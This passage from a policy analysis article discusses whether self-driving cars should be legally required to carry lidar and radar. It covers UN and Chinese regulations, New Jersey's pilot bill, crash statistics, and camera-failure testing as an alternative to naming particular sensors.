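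A good camera can meet such a requirement in daylight. At 130 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide appears about 13 pixels wide to a camera with 58 pixels per degree. The manufacturer has to show that its software can detect a pedestrian at that size, and testers check this with motorcycle and pedestrian targets at the outer edges of the neighbouring lanes.

No car can detect objects at its full range in all conditions, so the regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for poor visibility, such as slowing the car or handing control back to the driver. Under the regulation, a single perception error should also not create a dangerous situation. That provision encourages overlapping sensors, which may be why people think the regulation requires several kinds, but a manufacturer can try to meet it with overlapping cameras. Mercedes-Benz, the first company to win approval under the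 regulation, chose to use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

The newer UN Regulation No. 185, which covers driverless cars more generally, doesn't prescribe particular sensors either. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and authorities check it through audits and tests. A vision-only system could in principle pass, but its maker would have to explain what the car does when its cameras are dazzled or blocked.

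### China's perception rule

China's standard, *Safety Requirements for Automated Driving Systems of Intelligent and Connected Vehicles*, is the best candidate for a ban on camera-only automated driving. According to Huxiu, the version published in June 2026 requires Level 3 systems to have redundant perception and forbids them from relying on a single type of signal, such as vision. If that is accurate, a system that watches the road only with cameras could not qualify. Tesla could still sell driver assistance in China, since a human remains responsible when using it.

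Huxiu is unreliable on the details. It says UN Regulation No. 157 requires several kinds of sensor, but the regulation does not. It also says New Jersey would require radar at Level 3 and lidar at Level 4, but the bill's sensor rule covers only Levels 4 and 5 and names neither sensor.

According to Huxiu, the Chinese standard also requires a forward detection range of at least 130 metres at 120 km/h, the same figure as in the UN regulation. Huxiu argues that this requirement alone rules out cameras, because they cannot see 130 metres when fog limits visibility to 100. In such fog, a dark object 130 metres away keeps about 2% of its contrast. But lidar would struggle too, because its light has to cross the fog twice, and only about one part in 2,400 of the light that would return in clear air gets back to the sensor. Radar could still measure that far, but nobody should be driving at 120 km/h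 in such fog. A sensible range requirement makes the car slow down when it cannot see far enough, whichever sensors it has.

### The case for requiring equipment

The best argument for requiring particular sensors is that evidence of safe results comes too late. A fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do, and the public bears the risk in the meantime. New Jersey's requirement of 50,000 supervised miles is far too small to provide that evidence sooner. On ordinary American streets, cars are in about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver would have an 81% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash, and a driver who crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance. The requirement would catch a very bad system but could easily pass a mediocre one, especially since a human would be there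 to prevent crashes.

Tesla's own data show why judging by results is difficult. Descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, which the company had kept confidential, became public in May 2026. Alvarez counts 19 incidents since the Austin service began, most of them minor or caused by other road users, and no major crash that was the system's fault. None of the 19 involved a car with an empty driver's seat. This is reassuring about the individual crashes, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage, and the cars had still covered little distance without a driver.

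An inspector can check in a few minutes whether a car has lidar and radar, before it carries any passengers. A rule requiring these sensors doesn't depend on companies publishing their mileage. It also addresses the danger of all a car's cameras failing at once, which happens too rarely for crash records to reveal quickly.

### The case against

Requiring a sensor does not ensure that a car will use it well. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg and the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian both had the equipment New Jersey would require. A law requiring radar would not have prevented the two Tesla crashes with lorries in Florida either, because those cars already had it.

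The bill partly addresses this objection by requiring the sensors to be "capable of detecting and tracking obstacles". But it doesn't specify an obstacle size, distance or speed. Without those figures, an inspector can confirm that the sensors are installed, but not that they are good enough.

Naming equipment in a law can also make a design hard to change. A company that found a cheaper way to cover for failed cameras would need the legislature to change the law before using it. This objection is weaker for New Jersey's bill than for a permanent rule, because the whole act would expire when the state submits its report on the pilot, due within six months of the programme's end. The sensor requirement would by then have lasted about three and a half years. But a legislature may find it easier to renew a rule than to write a new one, and other states may copy the clause without the expiry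 date.

American airbag rules first required a safe result and later a particular device. In the 1980s NHTSA required cars to protect people in the front seats automatically in a crash test, and manufacturers could use either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. In 1991 Congress required airbags by name. By then both devices had been in ordinary cars for years, so there was experience with each to compare. Driverless cars with and without lidar don't yet have comparable records.

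A rule that matches the leading companies' equipment can also protect them from competition. The law professors Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) want regulators to encourage competition among robotaxi companies by permitting open entry. In New Jersey, the requirement for $5 million of insurance per car may be a greater barrier to small companies than the sensors. A business association told the Senate committee that the requirement would limit the number of firms that could take part, and suggested applying the amount to a whole fleet instead, according to New Jersey Monitor. Tesla could afford both the insurance and the sensors, so its objection is mainly to the change in design and the extra cost of each car.

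### Testing the car when its cameras cannot see

A legislature worried about camera failure could require companies to show how their cars behave when cameras fail. Testers would drive the car at a pedestrian dummy in darkness, glare and fog, then cover one camera or all of them. The car would pass if it stopped in time or had already slowed enough, whatever sensors it used.

Parts of this approach are already in use:

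- The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has rated new cars since 2022 on how well they brake for pedestrian dummies in the dark, with dipped headlights and with full beam.
- NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking includes pedestrian tests in darkness and doesn't specify a sensor.
- Under UN Regulation No. 157, authorities can simulate the failure of individual components and check how the car reacts.
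- The French research institute Cerema has a facility in Clermont-Ferrand where it can produce fog and rain for testing sensors.

The first two evaluate driver assistance. A driverless car would have to meet a much stricter requirement, and a few successful runs cannot show that its failure rate is as low as one in 100,000. But a car that fails repeatedly on a test track should not be on a public road without a driver, and the test would reveal those failures before anyone got hurt.

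A test with covered cameras would also give different results for services on slow streets and on motorways. Suppose all the cameras fail on a car doing 50 km/h, and it brakes at 5 m/s² in its lane, relying on its last picture of the road. It stops in 2.8 seconds and 19 metres. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second could move almost 4 metres in that time, enough to step from the pavement into the car's path. At 110 km/h the car would need 6.1 seconds and 93 metres, and it would stop in a motorway lane. Separate power supplies and overlapping cameras might make a total failure rare enough to accept on slow streets, but it would be much harder to do without a second way of sensing the road on a motorway.

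Companies could tune their cars to pass a fixed set of tests, so testers would need to vary the dummies, speeds and lighting without notice. They would also have to decide how bright the glare and how thick the fog should be, which are technical decisions that a legislature is badly placed to make. New Jersey's bill already gives its transportation department the means to do this, because the department must set up closed testing sites and can add any requirement it considers necessary for safety. It could cover a car's cameras at one of those sites and see whether the car stops.
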